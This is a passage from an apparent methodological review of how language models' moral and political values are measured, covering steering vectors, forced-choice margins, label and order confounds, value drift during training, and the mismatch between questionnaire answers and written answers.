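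MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, gives a cleaner comparison. Steering used the same layers and strength as for NormBank. It favoured the original label in all five new labellings for Gemma, Llama and Mistral. For Qwen, it favoured the meaning in all five, by an average of 1.97 nats. Qwen's unsteered accuracy reached 83 percent, whereas Mistral's never exceeded 45 percent. Models that understand a task may be easier to steer by meaning, but Gemma had an accuracy of about 65 percent and the largest label advantage of all.

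*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that steering can act on a choice before the model prepares its output. The researchers steered models from one software tool to another, for example from one that fetches the weather to one that takes notes. They then removed the part of each steering vector that directly raised the scores of tool names. After this, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched at the last layer, while 92 to 100 percent of the switches survived in the middle layers. This fits the pattern of depth on NormBank, but renaming the tools weakened the vectors, so part of the effect probably still depended on the names.

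### Building vectors without the labels

These results suggest building moral vectors from text that contains no answer options, or at least from earlier layers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also lists answer format among the unintended differences a vector can pick up from contrasting prompts. The vectors in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* avoid this problem because they were built from vignettes without answer letters.

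If the prompts must include options, the researcher can balance the labels while building the vector. Gao and colleagues extracted a vector in each of the six labellings, averaged them, and rescaled the result to the original length. In the 108-version test, this reduced the advantage of label over meaning in every model, and a slight advantage remained only in Mistral (0.17 nats). In the original labelling, the balanced vector produced a shift of 1.26 nats, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. But when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the balanced vector produced the larger shift, 3.91 nats compared with 2.85. Testing only in the original labelling would therefore have made the better vector look worse. The researchers built and tested the balanced vector on the same six labellings, so it may do less well in other formats.

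Another option is to remove the unwanted part of the steering vector afterwards. *DecodeShare* (2026) identifies a small subspace that models use when answering many different tasks, shows that common steering vectors overlap it, and projects it out. The NormBank results are a reason for caution, because almost nothing useful remained after a similar removal.

A vector can act on what the labels mean without improving the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the models distinguish the chef from the engineer by comparing how strongly the models favoured the higher category in each context. Neither the original nor the balanced vector improved this ranking overall. The same vector acts on every question, so one that promotes "expected" for the chef also promotes it for the engineer. Similarly, a loyalty vector might make a model choose the loyal option more often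 without making it better at recognising when loyalty matters.

### Predicting success from the output tokens

A researcher can check directly which tokens a vector promotes. At the end of the model, a normalisation step and a matrix $W_U$ turn the final activations into logits. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the same operation to the steering vector $\mathbf d$:

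$$C(\mathbf d)=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf d)$$

If the target token has a high score in $C(\mathbf d)$, the vector points towards that token. Across concepts such as continents and materials, this score correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with how much steering raised the token's probability. For the vector for odd and even numbers, the word "odd" scored below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering with that vector had almost no effect.

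A related measure predicted success even better. Billa applied the output step to the model's activations at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded how often the correct answer ranked first. The best layer's accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across up to 24 concepts in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

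All the answers in these tests were single tokens, as in most forced-choice tests. If steering works best when a vector points at the answer token, a large shift towards "B" may well mean that the vector points at "B". Researchers should therefore report $C(\mathbf d)$ for the answer labels alongside the margin shift.

However, a vector can still work when the labels score low. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built vectors from worked examples of tasks such as naming a country's capital. One vector, added at layer 4 of a Llama model, produced the right capital 88 percent of the time. Without steering, the logit lens placed the right answer among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6 percent of questions at any layer. Even vectors with accuracy above 90 percent mapped to meaningless word fragments.

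The two studies probably disagree because Billa's vector promoted one fixed answer, while Nadaf's had to produce a different capital for each country. A loyalty vector should work more like Nadaf's, since it has to raise the probability of A when A is the loyal option and of B when B is. If it shifts the margin toward the loyal option in both cases without pointing at either letter, that would be much better evidence that steering moves the value than a result from a vector that points at B.

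### Checks that separate meaning from label

With two options, relabelling works like swap averaging, but applied to the margin shift instead of the margin. Suppose a frozen vector shifts the loyalty margin by 1.6 nats when the loyal option is B and by −0.6 nats when it is A. Half the sum, 0.5 nats, is the shift toward loyalty, and half the difference, 1.1 nats, is the shift toward the letter B or its position. Reporting only the average would hide the larger effect of the label or position.

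Other checks need different questions or access to the model's activations.

| Check | If the vector moves the label | If the vector moves the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A and B with new labels | The shift shrinks or disappears | The shift remains |
| Ask easy, unrelated questions with the same labels | The model makes errors towards one label | Accuracy stays the same |
| Add a constant to one label's logit instead of steering | The answers change as they do under steering | The answers change differently |
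| Remove the output-sensitive part of the vector | Most of the shift disappears | Most of the shift remains |

Yuan and Vlachos recommend comparing steering with adding a constant to the label's logit, and also recommend a version of the easy-question check that stays within the same subject. In their logic tests, adding a constant gave exactly the same accuracy as steering on all three further benchmarks, which is strong evidence that the vector acted on the label. For the first check, Gao and colleagues also tried nonsense words such as "dax" as labels. This works only if the unsteered model can remember what the words mean. Two Llama 2 models answered only 71 to 75 percent of questions about these meanings correctly, so the researchers did not rely on those results.

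A vector can pass the relabelling test without promoting the intended value if it strengthens whichever answer the model already gives the higher probability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from correct minus wrong answers to questions about social bias and safety. In a small Gemma model, the vector favoured the answer the model had already given the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

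If a model already prefers the loyal option under both labellings, such a vector will raise the loyalty margin under both, so relabelling will not reveal the problem. To detect it, the test set needs some pairs where the model initially prefers loyalty and others where it initially prefers care, because the vector will lower the loyalty margin on the care pairs. This mix also helps to detect flattening.

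## Measuring value change after training

Training is harder to assess than steering, because examples that teach a new value can also teach the model how to format an answer, how confident to be and when to refuse. Each of these can change the probability margin even if the model's values stay the same.

A base model may not provide a usable starting margin. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave three base models survey questions with numbered options and took the number with the highest logit as the answer. The models chose option 1 on at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set. Compared with that baseline, learning to read the options would by itself have looked like a large change of opinion. The researchers therefore excluded the base models and compared only models that had learned the answer format.

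### When training scales every margin

Suppose three moral items have margins of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 nats before training. The table compares two things training might do to them.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| Every margin doubles | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.87 |
| Every margin rises by 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Doubling every margin doubles the mean, but the model makes the same three choices and the items keep their order. Adding 0.43 to every margin raises the mean by the same amount but changes the third choice. The mean alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has become more confident or has moved towards the target value.

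Doubling every margin has the same effect as halving the temperature, the number by which software divides the logits before sampling. Training can build a similar change into the weights. To detect it, a researcher can plot each item's new margin $m'_i$ against its old margin $m_i$ and fit a line:

$$m'_i=a+k\,m_i+e_i$$

The slope $k$ shows how much the margins have stretched or shrunk. The offset $a$ is the predicted new margin for an item on which the model was undecided, and $e_i$ is the item's distance from the line. If $\bar m$ is the mean old margin, the mean margin shift is

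$$\bar m'-\bar m=a+(k-1)\,\bar m$$

In the doubling example, $a$ is 0 and the whole shift of 0.43 comes from the slope. In the other example, $k$ is 1 and the whole shift comes from the offset. The slope term disappears when $\bar m$ is zero, which is another reason to balance the items between the two values.

The fitted line can mislead if training changes how the model reacts to wording. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in the old margins comes from wording effects that training replaces with new, unrelated ones. Even if values and confidence stay the same, the expected slope is 0.7, and with a mean old margin of 1 nat the expected offset is 0.3 nats. This result looks like a loss of confidence combined with a shift in values. Averaging each item over several paraphrases reduces this error.

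As with steering, non-moral items, such as choices between two hobbies for a visitor, can show whether a change is specific to morality. They need the same format as the moral items and similar starting margins. Suppose the line relating their margins after training to their margins before has a slope of 2 and an offset of 0.1 nats. A moral margin of 0.5 nats should then become 1.1. If it becomes 1.6, the extra 0.5 nats is specific to the moral item. Factual questions are a poor match because training may raise their margins by teaching the model the answers.

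Liu and colleagues' results suggest that changes in confidence can be large. They trained the three models on various mixtures of survey answers typical of social groups such as Democrats or Republicans. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Others went through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model samples several answers and learns from their relative rewards, or through both.

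After training on equal numbers of answers from each group, most models agreed about equally with both groups, but their confidence varied widely with the training method. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), confidence was below 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning alone, about 0.7 with DPO added, and over 0.9 with DPO and then GRPO added. For a question with two options, confidence of 0.25 corresponds to a margin of about 1.3 nats in either direction, and 0.9 to about 4.3 nats. The typical margin could therefore more than triple while the overall balance of choices stayed the same.

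### When an item stops measuring the same thing

Comparing a model before and after training requires measurement invariance, just as comparing countries does. An item has to relate to the value in the same way on both occasions. In a simple model, the margin on item $i$ is

$$m_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the value, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item responds to it, and $\tau_i$ collects everything else about the item. If primes mark the quantities after training, the margin shift is

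$$m'_i-m_i=(\tau'_i-\tau_i)+(\lambda'_i\theta'-\lambda_i\theta)$$

Only if $\tau_i$ and $\lambda_i$ stay the same does this reduce to $\lambda_i(\theta'-\theta)$, the change in the value multiplied by the item's sensitivity.

Safety training could easily break this condition. The sports-club question mentions a beating and the police, so a model trained to be cautious about violence may recommend telling the police regardless of how much weight it gives to loyalty. Suppose the loyalty margin on this item falls by 5 nats and the margins on nine other loyalty items don't change. The average falls by 0.5 nats, which looks like a moderate loss of loyalty, but the median shift is zero, and the item lies far below the line on the plot of new against old margins. A question that the model has started to refuse is an equally poor measure of loyalty. Researchers should therefore look at each item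 separately and decide before training how large a rise in refusals will disqualify it.

If caution lowers the loyalty margin on every item by the same amount, the data will look exactly like a fall in loyalty, and inspecting single items won't help. The researcher needs some items where the loyal option is also the cautious one, such as keeping a friend's medical history from a curious stranger. Growing caution should raise the loyalty margin on these items and lower it on items like the sports-club question, while a real fall in loyalty should lower it on both kinds of item.

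Measures taken from a model's activations also need invariance. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". It measured where each version's activations fell along the direction that best separated Republicans from Democrats. Tam had found this direction earlier by training a classifier on about 190,000 tweets by members of the US Congress.

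Post-training cut the standard deviation of the scores from 0.235 to 0.070. The text also became more balanced. The base model completed the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained model called the subject complex and began listing arguments on each side. But Tam trained the classifier only on the post-trained model, and warns against interpreting the base model's scores as partisan positions. Part of the drop in standard deviation may therefore come from applying a direction learned from one model to another. Training a classifier for each version would avoid this, but then the two sets of scores might not be on the same scale.

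The mean score also rose from 0.101 to 0.169, further towards the Republican side, even though the text had become neutral. Tam traced 68 percent of the final score to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. About another fifth came from a feature that responds to formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republican tweets. The post-trained model often writes this way, so part of its apparent lean came from its style.

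Tam concludes that post-training left the model's partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. Adding features for partisan rhetoric to the activations changed the base model's text but not the post-trained model's, which stayed balanced. The disconnection can't be complete, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing the post-trained model along the full partisan direction made it write partisan text. Tam studied only one model, and attributes the change to learning from human feedback although the post-trained version had also been trained to follow instructions.

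Its argument about forced choice doesn't depend on this mechanism. Many reports that chatbots lean left come from tests that make the model agree or disagree. A model that would otherwise present both sides can't do so on such a test, so its answer may only show which side it picks when it has to choose.

### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided this constraint by letting models write freely. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The researchers repeated the test at many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) while training four Llama and Qwen base models.

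Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets' contents. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

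A two-option margin could miss the WildChat effect entirely. Suppose the probabilities of support, opposition and neutrality are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 before training and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 afterwards. The log-ratio of support to opposition is 0.69 nats both times, although most answers are now neutral. It's debatable whether growing neutrality is a change in values. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average distribution of stances, so growing neutrality is a value change by their definition. On another view, the model has only become more reluctant to state a position.

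Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the stances less, and Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal. But on three topics, the probability of support rose by between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the algorithm. On immigration, the largest rise was 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

The researchers suspected that the effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style. To test this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides on 9,453 prompts. DPO with the supportive answers marked as preferred raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, which stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one is far enough ahead, raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had no effect. The same preference data can therefore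 produce very different shifts depending on the training method, so a small shift doesn't show that the data contained no values.

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly, but measured the result with fixed options. For political party, they took 200 questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, and trained on paraphrases of half of them. After supervised fine-tuning on data with 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama matched the Democrats on 72 percent of the trained questions where it matched either group. With 40 percent Democratic answers in the data, the figure was 26 percent. Llama's answers were more lopsided than the training data in both cases, which the researchers call amplification.

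Part of the amplification may come from counting only the top answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would match the training mixture exactly, but it would score 100 percent because that answer would always be its top choice. When Liu and colleagues used the full distributions instead, amplification remained but was smaller, especially after supervised fine-tuning, where the models were least confident.

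Reversing the options raises a more serious doubt. All the training examples listed the options in their original order. When the researchers reversed the options but kept the numbers in ascending order, the effect of training usually reversed, so more Democratic training data produced more agreement with Republicans. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which number to give instead of which opinion to hold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned preferences tied to the labels, but still describe the overall result as a change in value preferences. Swap averaging would probably have removed much of the measured effect. Randomising the order and labels during training would be a better safeguard, because no number would then predict the intended answer.

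Models whose final scores don't differ can still differ in how firmly they hold to their answers, depending on their training history. Liu and colleagues told Llama models that leaned Democratic to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14 percent for those that had leaned Democratic throughout.

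### When two tests disagree about the same training

Training can also change how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the instructions. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested this with models that judged whether a passage answered a search query. The study ranked passages by a margin, the log-probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant", and scored each ranking from 0 to 1. It repeated the test with ten paraphrased instructions before and after fine-tuning.

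Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.20 to 0.48 with one paraphrase, but only from 0.48 to 0.54 with another. The gains differed mostly because the untrained model scored much lower with the first paraphrase. A researcher who used only that wording would have reported more than four times the gain found with the second. The same could happen with moral items if the untrained model misreads some of them.

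In a separate test on product searches, Choi compared two ways of reading Qwen3 8B's answers. The model wrote its answer in free generation, while forced choice compared the probabilities of the two labels. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across ten instructions, including results for two versions of the fine-tuned model trained with different instructions.

| | Before training | First training instruction | Second training instruction |
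|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training made the model more sensitive to wording when measured by free generation, but sensitivity fell slightly or barely changed when measured by forced choice. The model wrote a valid label 99.8 percent of the time, so invalid answers can't explain the disagreement. Average accuracy was also similar under both methods. The differences are only a few thousandths and come from one model with three training runs per instruction, so the direction of each change is uncertain. Still, high accuracy and correct formatting didn't guarantee that the two methods agreed about the effect of training.

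### Runs with an opposite target

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* shows how to isolate a small effect when training moves the margin for many other reasons. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge, usually a copy of the same model with a strong preference for one animal, scored each list, and the researchers used GRPO to train the models on the scores. They tested whether the judge's preference had passed to the models even though the lists never named the animal.

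The main experiment compared individual runs using the log-probabilities of two animal names inside fixed answer templates. It didn't use two-option questions for this comparison because the sign of the result often reversed when the options swapped places. The template method still measures a margin, but its prompt lists no options, so option order can't distort the result.

Each run had a partner that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but whose judge liked a different animal. If $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_E$ are the changes in the margin between the two animals under the two judges, half their difference estimates the effect of the judge's preference:

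$$S=\frac{\Delta B_T-\Delta B_E}{2}$$

The table shows why the partner is necessary. It gives averages over eight pairs of Llama runs that wrote only numbers.

| | Change in the sloth-over-lemur margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Judge that likes sloths | −0.59 |
| Judge that likes lemurs | −0.77 |
| Average of the two | −0.68 |
| Half the difference | +0.09 |

Training lowered the margin under both judges, but lowered it less when the judge liked sloths. Without the partner runs, the judge that liked sloths would have seemed to turn the model against them. Across the whole experiment, the change shared by both judges' runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the judge's effect.

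The researchers found a reliable effect in 18 of 46 combinations of model, judge type, writing task and animal pair. For two combinations, they also retrained the models using the average of both judges' scores. The models changed about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the difference between the judges caused the transfer. The effects were small. An $S$ of 0.035 means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs by only 7 percent between the partner runs.

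### Controls for a training study

For a moral training study, the equivalent of the partner run is a second model trained towards the opposite value. If one model is trained on loyal choices and the other on caring choices for the same questions, taking half the difference between their margin shifts removes any effect the two kinds of training share. The result can't show whether the loyal or the caring examples shifted the margin more.

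A neutral fine-tune helps separate the effect of the loyalty content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The researcher trains another copy of the model with the same settings, on the same number of examples with the same length and format, but with content unrelated to loyalty. If the loyalty margin rises by 1.1 nats after loyalty training and by 0.8 nats after neutral training, only 0.3 nats can be attributed to the loyalty content. The neutral examples should also use the answer labels in the same proportions, or the two copies will still differ in which labels they favor.

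All of these runs need repeating with several random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of Liu and colleagues' agreement score was typically between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and method. In the sloth experiment, 14 of 16 pairs of runs moved in the judge's direction, so a researcher with a single pair would have had a one-in-eight chance of getting the wrong sign. Three pairs that all move in the same direction are still weak evidence, because that would happen a quarter of the time with no real effect. With eight pairs, it would happen less than 1 percent of the time. More test items can't replace more seeds, since the same chance elements of a training run affect the results on every item.

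Measuring the margin at several checkpoints shows when a shift appears and whether it lasts. If the loyalty margin jumps in the first few steps, while the model is learning the answer format, and then stays flat, the format is a likely cause. A shift can also reverse during training. In one of the judge-score study's later experiments, judges that favored persuasive answers first made Qwen models describe themselves as more persuasive than their partners, with an effect of up to 0.76 standard deviations, but by the last checkpoint the effect was −0.41. Researchers should therefore choose the final checkpoint in advance and report the whole curve, so that they can't pick the checkpoint where the shift looks best.

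## Values in forced choices and in written answers

Almost all the scores so far come from questions with a fixed set of answers, but most language model users ask open questions. If someone asks what to do about the clubmate who beat up a stranger, a model might suggest persuading him to go to the police himself. Unlike a margin between telling the police and keeping quiet, a free-text measure can record that answer, because it scores the values in what a model writes when given no options.

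Studies that compare forced-choice margins with written answers mostly find weak agreement between the two in how they rank a model's values, so margins may not predict written answers well. The studies also disagree about which values rank higher in written answers than in forced choices.

### The same conflicts in two formats

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) built ConflictScope, a pipeline that poses value conflicts in both formats. ConflictScope picks two values from a list the researcher supplies and generates a scenario in which an assistant has to trade one off against the other. For example, an adult might want help with a risky diet, which sets harmlessness against the user's autonomy. In the multiple-choice version, the model being tested picks an option. In the open-ended version, another model writes the user's message, and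 the model being tested replies freely. ConflictScope uses these replies to rank the values.

In the open-ended version, models shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal values such as user autonomy. A model may choose the cautious option from a list and still help when a user asks. But part of the change could come from the scoring, because a written reply can both help with the diet and warn against it, while a multiple-choice answer can't. The rankings also changed with instructions, as a system prompt with a detailed ordering of values improved the match with a target ranking by 14 percent.

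The gap between formats varies by model. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, described government actions that restrict a right for another goal, such as public safety. For most of the models in this comparison, they read the probabilities of the ratings from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They also sampled written answers, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. The two sets of ratings were similar for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B but far apart for Llama 3.3 70B in every language.

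Samway and colleagues also compared the models with four people on 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the people in its direct ratings, but nine of eleven did in their written answers, mostly by accepting more restrictions. The sample is too small to show that the direct ratings matched. Accepting more government restrictions is not a move towards autonomy, so the shift towards autonomy that ConflictScope found may apply to requests from users but not to questions about policy.

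### Short decisions and long arguments

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared one-line decisions with long answers from base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the one-line decisions, they used 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each labelled with the values it supports. In one, Emma must decide whether to publicly disclose her health status. Disclosing supports honesty and courage, among other values, and not disclosing supports privacy and independence. They estimated the strength of 301 values from the models' decisions with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games.

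For the long test, they told the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected their most preferred values. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. If value $v$ first appears in argument $j_v(r)$ of reply $r$, which has $k$ arguments, its score is

$$w_v=-\frac{1}{|R_v|}\sum_{r\in R_v}\frac{j_v(r)}{k}$$

where $R_v$ is the set of replies that mention the value. A value that tends to come up early gets a higher score.

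Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though post-trained models were somewhat more consistent than base models. The long-answer scores also varied with the number of arguments. Scores from five arguments poorly matched those from 10 or 20, which were closer to each other. Researchers therefore can't treat free text as a single standard for checking forced choices.

The scoring probably understates the agreement. The formula ignores how often a value appears. If privacy appears in one reply out of a hundred, as the first of ten arguments, it scores −0.1. If honesty appears in all hundred, always as the second argument, it scores −0.2, so privacy ranks higher. With 301 values, many estimates must also rest on few dilemmas. When Nair and Wang sampled the OLMo model's long answers repeatedly, the answers were inconsistent with each other, which could explain much of their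 weak agreement with the short test. A list of arguments sorted by preference is also closer to a ranking exercise than to ordinary advice.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They asked a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed particular cases, such as a car that can swerve away from five pedestrians and hit someone else. If $P$ is a principle, the deviation is

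$$D=\left|\Pr(P\mid\text{context})-\Pr(P)\right|$$

The deviation averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash over 23 general questions. A deviation of 0.37 could mean that a model endorses a principle 80 percent of the time in general but follows it 43 percent of the time in particular cases. But some general questions don't test the same preference as their particular cases. One is about whether people put looks above financial success when choosing a partner, while its particular cases have the model choose between two people. A model can answer that people care most about looks without having that preference in its own choices.

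Both halves of this test use fixed answers, so moving from general to particular questions can change a model's choices even when the answer format stays the same. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a similar gap with a larger set of questions. They gave ten models Schwartz's values questionnaire and 15,000 questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, each with four actions that reflected different values. Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at 0.32 in models and 0.41 in people. Kirgis cites a study by Nunes and colleagues that found this kind of inconsistency between the original moral foundations questionnaire and the vignettes.

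The low correlation in the Reddit study may be due more to the actions than to the models. Every pair of models made almost the same choices (0.99 or higher), and the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's. If the benevolent action is usually the best advice, nearly everyone will choose it, whatever their questionnaire scores.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice in an imaginary dilemma doesn't reveal a preference, because the model faces no consequences. By that standard, most moral forced-choice items measure stated preferences, even when they describe a concrete case. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more than long versions of creative ones. This design is hard to apply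 to loyalty, because a model has no real clubmate to betray.

### Questionnaire ratings and everyday replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared language models' questionnaire answers with the likelihood the models assigned to realistic replies. They gave eight open-weight models a long and a short questionnaire about Schwartz's ten values, and a long and a short one about five personality traits. The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions that people asked chatbots or advice forums, with five possible replies to each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted towards benevolence, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's benevolence scores.

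For each value, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities that a model gave to the replies linked to that value. They then ranked the values by these averages and compared this ranking with the model's ranking from the questionnaires. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
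| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Agreement between the long values questionnaire and the replies ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B. In people, by contrast, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies new participants would identify with, so the questionnaire and the replies are related.

This gap can't come from using probabilities instead of written text, because the reply scores are also log-probabilities. In the main comparison, the models wrote their questionnaire ratings. Song and colleagues also tested four models by reading the ratings from token probabilities, and the post-trained versions still had an average agreement of only 0.34 with the replies for values.

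The reply scores are sums over tokens, so longer replies tend to score lower. A value linked mostly to long replies would therefore rank low for reasons unrelated to values. Dividing the scores by length did not remove the gap, but common phrases still score higher than rare ones. Comparing replies to the same question, as a margin does, would remove differences between questions.

### Questions that reveal what they test

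Song and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily models can tell what questionnaire items measure. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness, so a model can recognise the trait and give the socially desirable answer each time. An everyday reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a friend's weekly cinema outing doesn't make it obvious what is being measured. When the researchers asked the models which values and traits an item measured, the average accuracy score (1 is perfect) was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the questionnaires but only 0.09 for Value Portrait.

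The questionnaire answers also grouped by value, but the replies did not. On the long values questionnaire, the intended value explained 53 percent of the variation between items, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. For the replies, it explained about 4 percent, no more than chance. Values explained 8.4 percent of the variation in human ratings of the same replies, compared with 2.3 percent expected by chance, so the replies do differ in ways that people notice.

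Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items in the two long questionnaires to test their explanation. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | Values, original | Values, rewritten | Traits, original | Traits, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition of what items measure | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Variation explained by the value or trait | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |
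| Agreement with replies | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The results fit the explanation more clearly for traits than for values. Trait answers became less consistent in all eight models, but value answers did so in only five, and their average fall in consistency could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The test on values was also weak because the models still recognised most of the rewritten value items.

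The rewritten items are narrower and less transparent. One item on conformity describes someone who waits at a red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m. A person could value conformity and still drive on, so answers to such items might vary more even if nobody could tell what the originals measured. Giving both versions to people would help separate the effect of narrower items from the effect of less transparent ones.

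The results suggest that moral forced choices work better when the options are concrete acts rather than named values. The question "Which matters more, loyalty or care?" reveals to the model exactly what the researcher is testing. The sports-club question is less obvious, but the contrast is still easy to see because a loyal option appears next to a caring one.

Written answers to value conflicts also differ from questionnaire answers. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used GPT-4o to score their written answers. Compared with the long values questionnaire, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, and power fell in nine. Power instead rose in all eight models in Song and colleagues' replies, although both measures are meant to be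 closer to real use than a questionnaire. Some of that rise may be a statistical effect, because power ranks low on the questionnaires and a noisy second ranking would tend to move it up.

### Whether forced choice uncovers preferences or invents them

A model that would write "it depends" has to pick a side in a forced choice. The pick may show a weak preference the model would not otherwise express, or it may come from the option order or the wording. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 24 models. Their paper is also called *Mind the Gap*, but it is unrelated to the one about spaces before answer letters.

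The researchers used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. In the abstract questions, models chose which of two values should take priority. In the dilemmas, they chose between two actions in a given situation, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal" or "it depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings, then compared the ranking from the abstract questions with the ranking from the dilemmas.

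| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two options | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models gave neutral answers to the abstract questions between 48 and 100 percent of the time. With those answers removed, the abstract questions better predicted a model's choices in dilemmas. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models stopped choosing a side. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions to rank 16 values. The collapse in agreement between the rankings was therefore mainly due to a lack of data.

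The middle row is good evidence that forced choices can uncover preferences. Many models would have avoided choosing in the dilemmas if allowed, yet their forced choices agreed fairly well with the priorities in their unforced answers elsewhere, which purely arbitrary choices would not have done. A small preference can also add up over many questions. With a margin of 0.2 nats, a model would choose one value over the other about 55 percent of the time, or about 220 times in 400 independent choices, even if it answered "it depends" to every question when allowed.

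The abstract questions are harder to interpret. Agreement rose when models could decline to choose. Their forced answers may have been arbitrary, or they may have reflected real but weak preferences. Removing weak preferences would also raise agreement, because nearly tied values easily swap ranks. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence for arbitrary answers from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers looked close to random after corrections for order and label bias.

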